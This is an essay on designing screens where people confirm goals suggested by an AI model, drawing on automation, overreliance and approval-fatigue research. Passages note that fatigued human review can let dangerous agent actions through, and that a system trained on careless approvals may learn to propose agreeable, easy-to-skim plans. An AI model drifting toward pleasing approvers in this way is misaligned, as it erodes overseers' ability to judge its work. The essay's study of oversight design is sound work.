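The closest evidence on pausing comes from research on aircraft automation. In adaptive automation, a system moves tasks back and forth between the person and the machine. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss this approach in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing problems such as complacency.

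Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a single return to manual control. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions of the same kinds of simulated flight task as in the 1993 experiment on complacency, while automation managed the engines. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. The remaining participants kept the automation throughout.

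All the groups missed most of the failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had 10 minutes of manual control detected significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes than they had before, even though the automation was running again. This is promising for Lam and colleagues' proposal because a short period of manual work changed how people behaved afterwards.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) also found a benefit from leaving people more of the work. In simulated air traffic control, people who had been using less automation stepped in faster when the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft.

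Monitoring an engine resembles confirming goals in that an automated system is usually right, the person has other work to do, and their attention drifts away from checking. Doing the task by hand for a while makes them look again at what they had stopped checking.

But the display shows whether an engine has a fault, so ten minutes of manual control may have helped by reminding people what to look for and where. Writing a goal doesn't teach Mary to recognise an unsuitable suggestion in the same way, because she has to compare the suggestion with a preference that may be unsettled or may have changed since morning. Hilburn, who also studied adaptive automation, pointed out that most of the evidence for it came from control and monitoring tasks. The simulator results are a good reason to test pauses in which people write their own goals, but they don't show how large the benefit would be.

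Participants also took over the engine task for 10 minutes without a break, whereas typing a goal takes perhaps half a minute. A whole morning without suggestions would be a closer equivalent.

### What one entry in ten would cost

Suppose a system suggests 40 goals a day for a user to confirm, but replaces one in ten with a blank box where the user types the goal. If typing a goal takes 25 seconds longer than confirming one, the four typed entries add 100 seconds a day. The system still infers a goal for each blank box but keeps it hidden, so after 20 working days the designer can compare 80 typed goals with 80 hidden suggestions.

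Suppose 16 of the 80 pairs (20%) don't match. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 80) = about 0.09

The user's true mismatch rate is therefore probably between 11% and 29%. That is precise enough to distinguish a system that usually guesses well from one that is wrong half the time, but not to detect a small improvement after an update.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they may not be if, for example, all four of Mary's entries on a Tuesday concern the same section of her paper. If mismatches on the same day had a correlation of 0.3, the 80 pairs would give about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 12 points.

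The mismatch rate is most informative when compared with the rate at which the user changes visible suggestions. Over the same 20 days, she sees 720 visible suggestions. If she changes only 22 of them, or 3%, she accepts many goals that differ from what she would have typed. The 17-point gap may overstate over-acceptance, because she may have good reason to prefer some of the suggestions. Having her compare them with her own typed goals a few days later, without labels, would show whether she does.

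With a mismatch rate of 20%, the four entries replace an average of only 0.8 mismatched suggestions a day. Even if the typed goal were better every time, spending 100 seconds on them would save time overall only if each wrong goal would have wasted more than 125 seconds. For tasks too short to waste that much time, pausing is worthwhile only if it also makes the user more careful with the other 36 goals, as manual control did for engine failures. A designer can test this by pausing the system for a random half of users and seeing whether they reject more planted goals than the rest.

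A designer who only wants to measure mismatches can ask users to enter goals by hand much less often. If 50 such users paused once in every 100 confirmations, each would spend an average of 10 seconds a day on it. In 20 days the group would produce 400 pairs, enough to estimate the overall mismatch rate to within about 4 percentage points. The margin would probably be somewhat wider because one person's goals tend to resemble each other.

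The original budget of 80 entries would also cover two whole days without suggestions. The user would spend about 17 extra minutes typing on each of those days and none on the other 18. This is more like the flight experiment, and it gives people time to get back into the habit of deciding for themselves, but it is also more annoying, and two days may not be typical of the month. Since both schedules take the same total typing time, a designer could assign each to half of the users and compare how they handle suggestions afterwards.

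### Choosing the moment

| When the system asks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth confirmation | It is easy to explain and to budget for | People can see it coming |
| At random, one time in ten | It gives a fair estimate of the mismatch rate | It may interrupt someone in the middle of a task |
| At the start of a new task | It comes at a natural break, before suggestions have shaped the task | It misses goals that change later |
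| When the stakes are high | It puts the effort where a mistake costs most | The system has to recognise the stakes |

A fixed interval is the weakest of these schedules. Someone who knows they must enter every tenth goal by hand may think even less about the other nine. The prompt may also keep appearing at the same point in a routine, such as the last job before lunch.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded security warnings more often when the warnings interrupted another task, and far less often when they came at a quieter moment. They also note that people become used to repeated warnings, though varying the warnings' appearance slows this. Both findings are reasons to ask people for their goals at the start of a task, but not at the start of every task.

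Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing only in the small fraction of cases where software predicts it would substantially improve the decision. To apply this to goals, the system could estimate how long the work would take and how hard it would be to undo. It would make mistakes. For example, a request to tidy up a résumé can look routine when the person is deciding whether to leave a job. People should therefore be able to mark a task as important themselves.

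Software can also monitor the person to decide when to return to manual work. In the flight experiment, poor monitoring triggered the return to manual control, and Lagu compared performance and heart rate as triggers in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*. A goal-suggesting system has no running score of how well someone chooses goals. The nearest equivalent is a pattern in which a user accepts nearly every suggestion but often types a different goal when the suggestion is hidden. The system could ask that user for typed goals more often and everyone else less often.

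A sensible starting point is to ask users to enter their goal by hand at the start of any task likely to last more than a day, and otherwise to ask at random but more often at the start of a task. The designer then has to correct the mismatch rate for the uneven sampling. Suppose 10 of a user's 40 daily goals begin a new task, and the system asks about three of those and one of the other 30. If the true mismatch rate is 30% for new tasks and 15% for the rest, the rate across the four entries will average about 26%. Weighting each kind of goal by how often it occurs gives the correct rate, about 19%.

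### How manual entry goes wrong

People who want to get back to work may fill a blank box by pasting in the last goal they typed. Repeated text is easy to detect, but it isn't always a sign of carelessness, since Mary may spend three days fixing the same argument. A button marked "Same goal as before" would save her the typing and let her report that her goal hasn't changed. If she presses it after moving on to a different document, the system can prompt her to check whether the goal still applies.

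Another shortcut is to enter a one-word goal, such as "Writing". Whether a goal rules anything out is a better test than its length, since "Submit" may be a complete goal on the day of a deadline. "Fix the argument" passes this test because it favours one of Poppins's possible suggestions over another. A vague goal like "Writing" will match almost any hidden suggestion, so many such entries will make the system look more accurate than it is. The designer should count them separately instead of recording them as matches.

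People may also turn the feature off. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the commentator Riva argues that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate such demands, but that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that make them think, even when thinking would improve their decisions. Designers can easily count the share of users who disable manual entry. They should report it alongside any other figure about the feature, because the people who keep it on are probably more patient or more interested in their goals than those who turn it off. They should also offer a setting for fewer prompts, which loses less information than an off switch alone.

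The hardest failure to notice is a typed goal that past suggestions have shaped. After a month of reading "Enhance technical clarity", Mary may type "make the evaluation clearer" into an empty box and believe the idea was hers. Suggestions can influence even people who reject them, as Naaman and his colleagues found with opinions, so hiding a new suggestion does not remove the effect of earlier ones.

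This failure looks like success in the data. Suppose the mismatch rate falls from 20% in the first month to 10% in the third. The system may have become better at predicting what Mary wants, or its suggestions may have changed what she wants. Her goals may help show which happened, since in the second case they would probably become less varied and use more of the system's wording.

With Mary's consent, a designer can distinguish between the two explanations by saving some screens and typed goals from her first week and never using them to improve the system. In the third month, the designer runs the current system on those screens. If it matches her old goals better than the system did in her first week, the system has improved. If it matches them no better but matches her new goals much more often, Mary's goals have probably moved towards the suggestions, or her work has become easier to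 predict. Comparing her with new users who do similar work would help to tell which.

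## Designing the screen on which people review a suggestion

Even if people regularly enter goals by hand, they will see most suggested goals on a screen with a line of text and a few buttons. The designer decides how many goals the screen shows, what information it includes about them, how much work it takes to reject one, and whether the screen appears before or after the software starts work. Researchers have tested some of these choices on writing plans, data analysis and small design projects, but not on goals that people set for themselves.

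### One suggestion or several

Someone who sees a single AI result can easily treat it as the only reasonable one. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to show people the other results an agent could have produced. The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each considered two questions, including whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. The researchers had nine defensible analyses of each question, built from experts' choices, and the results ranged from negative to positive.

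For one question, participants saw a single analysis, which the researchers presented as an AI agent's work. For the other, they saw either three analyses or all nine. They marked what they believed before and after seeing the analyses.

People who saw several analyses moved less towards an extreme result. The weight they gave it fell by 0.63 standardised units (plausible range 0.24 to 0.99), or by 0.28 on the weight-of-advice scale. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the screen and found the material harder to take in. Showing nine analyses instead of three had no clear further benefit.

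The single analysis was always the most extreme of the nine in one direction, because the researchers wanted to measure how strongly it influenced participants. An ordinary agent's result would often be nearer the middle, where relying on one result does less harm. Seeing several analyses barely widened the range of answers that participants considered plausible, even though the analyses contradicted each other.

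Participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked them what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model to add or change. This is a good reason to show people alternatives, but it also suggests they will seldom look beyond the ones they see.

That is a bigger problem with goals. Experts had chosen the analyses to cover the reasonable options, but a single model writes all three of Mary's goals, so all three may share its slant. Several participants also used the middle of the numerical results as their answer, which isn't possible with goals like "Enhance technical clarity" and "Take the week off".

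The invented audit of 200 people illustrates how much extra options might help. Of the 80 people who wanted something other than a document, 60 (75%) received a suggestion to produce one. If the system made three independent suggestions to each of the 80, the chance that all three would be for documents would be 0.75³, or about 42%, so about 34 people would still see nothing of the kind they wanted. The number would probably be higher in practice, because a model's suggestions for the same screen tend to resemble each other.

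Those 34 people could compare the three goals carefully, choose the best one and still end up with a goal they didn't want. To avoid this, they would have to write their own, which people who see suggestions rarely do. Showing goals of different kinds would leave fewer people in this position and can also reduce a slant. A designer can measure the problem by recording people's goals beforehand, leaving anything similar out of the options and counting how many people write in their original goal.

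### Showing what the suggestion assumes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for a school trip. The agent finds a price that is correct only for pupils who live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the website, buys the tickets and has to pay a surcharge at the door. Checking the price does not help because the teacher never sees the agent's mistaken assumption that the pupils live in the state.

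The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues on flawed writing plans also compared two ways of making people think about a plan before judging it. The 214 participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. Then 45 answered a question about assumptions, picking a step and saying what the AI had taken for granted, either from a list or in their own words. Another 50 answered a what-if question, picking the most critical step and considering what would happen if it changed or failed. Another 59 answered both questions, and the other 60 just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

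People who questioned assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. This was the only difference in overreliance that was unlikely to be due to chance. Neither question reliably did better than the "Proceed" button. The results therefore show only that questioning assumptions worked better than asking "what if", although the researchers conclude that it reduced overreliance most effectively.

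A second analysis casts doubt on even that. After adjusting for the tasks and for differences between participants, the researchers put accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if question, which reverses the order in the unadjusted results. The flawed plans also appear easier to judge than the sound ones in the adjusted analysis, but harder in the unadjusted results. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted wrong answers as right ones, but the researchers describe the two sets of results as consistent.

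The results on effort are clearer. People found the tasks about as demanding overall with the questions as without them, and found the assumptions question less demanding than the two questions together. They rated the pair more helpful than either question alone, but answering both did not reliably reduce overreliance. A team that chose the version users rated most helpful would have picked the longest one without evidence that it worked better.

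Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people, who tried the screen with each question separately and with neither. Six preferred the assumptions question, four the what-if question and one neither. Both questions prompted people to return to steps of the plan they had skipped. While answering the assumptions question, one person realised that the plan relied on information the task did not contain. Another said the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

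A screen can also show assumptions without requiring the person to respond. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a panel developed at Google DeepMind that sits beside a person's chat with an agent. A language model follows the agent's work and writes short cards naming choices the agent made without being asked, such as a formula for how many dishes a shared meal needs. Other cards suggest ideas to explore. People can ask the panel questions without changing what the agent is doing.

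Sixteen employees of a large technology company each spent about 15 minutes on a task with Sidecar and 15 minutes on one without it. Half made short videos, and half built small web tools. They then rated both experiences from 1 to 7:

| Median rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted while waiting | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
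| I made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| I noticed choices I had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All these differences were reliable except the one for noticing unrequested choices, which the decision cards were meant to help people do. But six participants described discovering an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One of them, watching a game take shape, questioned the goal as well as the agent's method, saying "I realized maybe I want something else".

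Pu and colleagues compared the whole panel with no panel, so they can't separate the effect of the cards from that of the extra chat. Five participants also mentioned the tool's novelty, which may wear off.

The extra mental demand came partly from thinking harder about the task, which participants welcomed, and partly from working out how each card related to the agent's work. Cards were tiring when they came too often or concerned work too far ahead. One participant described a loop in which each suggestion led to another before they had finished with the first. A designer who didn't write code saw cards about an algorithm she was happy to leave to the agent.

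These results suggest that a goal screen should show one short assumption that the user can judge. Under "Enhance technical clarity", for example, Mary might read "Assumes this section stays in the paper". But if the model's suggestion doesn't match what Mary wants, the assumption it shows may not be the one that matters. A fixed question, such as "What would this goal make you put off?", would not depend on the model identifying the right assumption. Nobody has tested either version on goals.

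### Making no as easy as yes

Some design advice deliberately favours acceptance. *How to design an agent approval flow users actually understand* (agentinterface-co.pages.dev) recommends making the approve button more prominent than the reject button when the agent is confident. This is poor advice for suggested goals, because the agent's confidence may reflect how well it can do the work rather than whether the user wants it done.

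A fairer screen has buttons of the same size, preselects nothing and lets people reject a goal without typing, since having to type a correction can discourage them from saying no. If "Not this" opens a box that Mary must fill in, rejecting the goal still requires typing. The system could instead make the box optional and continue without an objective, as an ordinary chatbot does. Mary would lose no time, but she would probably get a somewhat less useful result, because participants in the Poppins experiment usually preferred outputs that used an objective.

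Making rejection easier will also lead people to reject some goals that suit them. Suppose the new buttons raise the acceptance threshold of the users in the signal-detection example by half a standard deviation. They would then accept about 175 of the 200 fitting goals instead of 190, and about 25 of the 50 planted ones instead of 35. The change is worthwhile if accepting an unsuitable goal does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a fitting one. It probably does when rejecting a goal takes one click and working on it would take all afternoon.

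### Reviewing before or after the work

Before the work starts, Mary can judge a suggested goal only by its wording. "Enhance technical clarity" may sound fine until she sees three pages of comments on her sentence structure. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue for letting an agent finish and then showing the alternatives, because stopping to ask about every unclear choice would wear people out. Many people also seem to find results easier to judge than plans. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, five started with the draft and four with the plan.

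However, a finished result can also lead people to accept a goal without considering it. Mary may keep a well-edited paragraph because she likes it, without asking whether she should have been editing that day. If the system has time to do a little work towards two different goals, it can show her a sample of each so that she compares the goals as well as the quality of the writing.

A review is often most useful just before the first step that would be hard to undo. On the teacher's trip to the aquarium, the agent can search for prices without asking, since a wasted search does little harm, but the teacher should see the assumption about residency before the agent buys anything.

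Long-term goals don't have such an obvious step. Mary can abandon a month-long goal whenever she likes, but she can't get back the weeks she has spent on it. A second review after the first day's work would limit that loss, and by then she would know more about what the goal involves than when she accepted it.

### What extra steps cost

If reviewing alternatives added 138 seconds to each of 40 goals a day, the reviewer would spend an extra hour and a half daily. Reading three short goals should be much quicker than comparing statistical analyses, but even 15 extra seconds per review would add ten minutes.

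The steps also lose their effect. Mitchell and colleagues attribute approval fatigue partly to users having to pursue their own aims while granting permissions, checking the agent's results and trying to foresee what could go wrong. Repetition adds to the problem. *The Are-You-Sure Confirmation Step Your Users Learned to Click Through* (tianpan.co, 2026) cites a study in which only 14% of users noticed that the text of a confirmation message had changed partway through. The figure is second-hand, but it suggests that new assumptions could go unread if they always appear in the same grey line above the same button.

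More reviewing can make people less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. More dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to approve every action than when the system sent the reviewer only about two-thirds of them. No real reviewers took part, so the result depends on how quickly Turan assumed that people tire.

People may also come to resent the extra steps. One interviewee in Ghosh and colleagues' study called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful", and it added little for people who already understood the AI's reasoning. As with manual entry, some people will probably switch such a step off.

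Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals can also make later suggestions worse. If a company trains its system on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the system may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. A system that suggests goals could similarly learn to propose agreeable, familiar ones. Usage logs can reveal this fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge staff.

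### Fewer reviews, placed by stakes

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, argues that designers should treat a person's attention as scarce. It recommends agreeing in advance on what an agent may do without asking, so that people review only the decisions that need their judgement. Related actions should appear together for a single review, and software should check anything that doesn't require judgement. Before a consequential step, the screen could offer alternatives instead of one recommendation, or show the question "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

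Mitchell and colleagues base these proposals on earlier research and do not test them together. They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, replying that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions whose consequences are harder to follow. That is a good answer for permission prompts but less convincing for a short suggested goal, which people can judge much as they would a search result.

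According to the paper, better screens would not be enough, because no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. Organisations would also need to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI.

Smashing Magazine's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (2026), a guide for designers, uses a matrix of impact and risk to decide which of an agent's decisions to show. For goals, it makes sense to consider how much is at stake and how easily the person could undo the work:

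| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake** | Start work and display the goal ("Tidy the reference list") | Ask for a quick confirmation ("Send the co-author a reminder") |
| **Much at stake** | Start on a copy and review the first result ("Restructure the argument") | Review fully before starting ("Withdraw the paper and submit it elsewhere") |

If two of Mary's 40 goals a day needed a full review, spending an extra 138 seconds on each would add less than five minutes to her day. She could give those two her attention because she would not have already clicked through the other 38.

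The system has to recognise which goals those are, and current models are unreliable at a similar task. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models records of 100 real programming sessions. Each record stopped just before the user objected to something the agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The models had to identify the decision that the user should have checked. The best score was about 0.52 out of 1, even with a method that organised the evidence for them.

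A designer should therefore not rely entirely on a model to decide which goals need a full review. Simple rules will catch many important cases. The system can ask for a full review whenever a goal will last more than a day, commits the user to something involving other people, or leads to a payment or a deletion. The user can see and change these rules, which would be difficult with a model's internal estimate of importance.

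### One confirmation screen, redesigned

Suppose Mary is deciding how to spend the next three days on her section. Every time she starts work, an assistant opens a screen headed "Your goal". The screen shows "Enhance technical clarity", with a large "Continue" button and a small "Edit" link below it.

The first change is to show the review screen only for longer tasks. For a ten-minute edit, the assistant now starts immediately and displays the goal above its output, with a button to undo the work. A three-day task is long enough to justify a full review.

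The review opens with an empty box and the question "What do you want to get done in the next three days?" Mary can skip the question, but she types "Fix the argument".

The assistant shows its own ideas only after that, under the heading "Suggestions" instead of "Your goal". It offers two of different kinds, "Enhance technical clarity" and "Ask a co-author whether this section belongs in the paper". Mary's goal appears beside them in her exact words.

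The assistant lists one assumption under each suggestion. It writes "Assumes the argument is settled" under the suggestion about clarity, and "Assumes you could still cut the section" under the one about talking with a co-author.

Each of the three goals has an identical "Choose" button, and the assistant preselects none of them. A fourth button, "None of these", lets Mary continue without a goal. Whatever she chooses, the assistant asks her once, after the first day's work, whether she wants to keep the goal or change it.

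| Change | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Full review only for longer or riskier work | Evidence that people tire of repeated prompts; the one-day limit is a judgement |
| Mary writes her goal first | Evidence from factual questions, with mixed results in later experiments |
| "Suggestions" replaces "Your goal" | Judgement, prompted by research on defaults |
| More than one option | Evidence from data analysis |
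| Options of different kinds | Judgement |
| One assumption under each suggestion | Weak and conflicting evidence from writing plans |
| Equal buttons and nothing preselected | Evidence on defaults, which vary widely in strength, and a weak effect of typing on rejection |
| A second review after the first day | Judgement |

On the old screen, Mary would probably have clicked "Continue". On the new one, she reads "Assumes the argument is settled", knows that it isn't, and chooses her own goal. The review takes perhaps a minute. The screen would have worked just as well if she had decided that clarity was the better use of three days.

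A designer should introduce these changes one at a time, each for a random half of users, and use planted goals to measure its effect. The heading and the buttons should come first because they take almost none of the user's time. The assumptions need a stricter test, since Mary has to read them on every full review. If showing them leads people to reject more planted goals but hardly any more fitting ones, they are worth keeping. If people reject more of both, the designer could probably get the same effect from the buttons alone and give Mary less to read.
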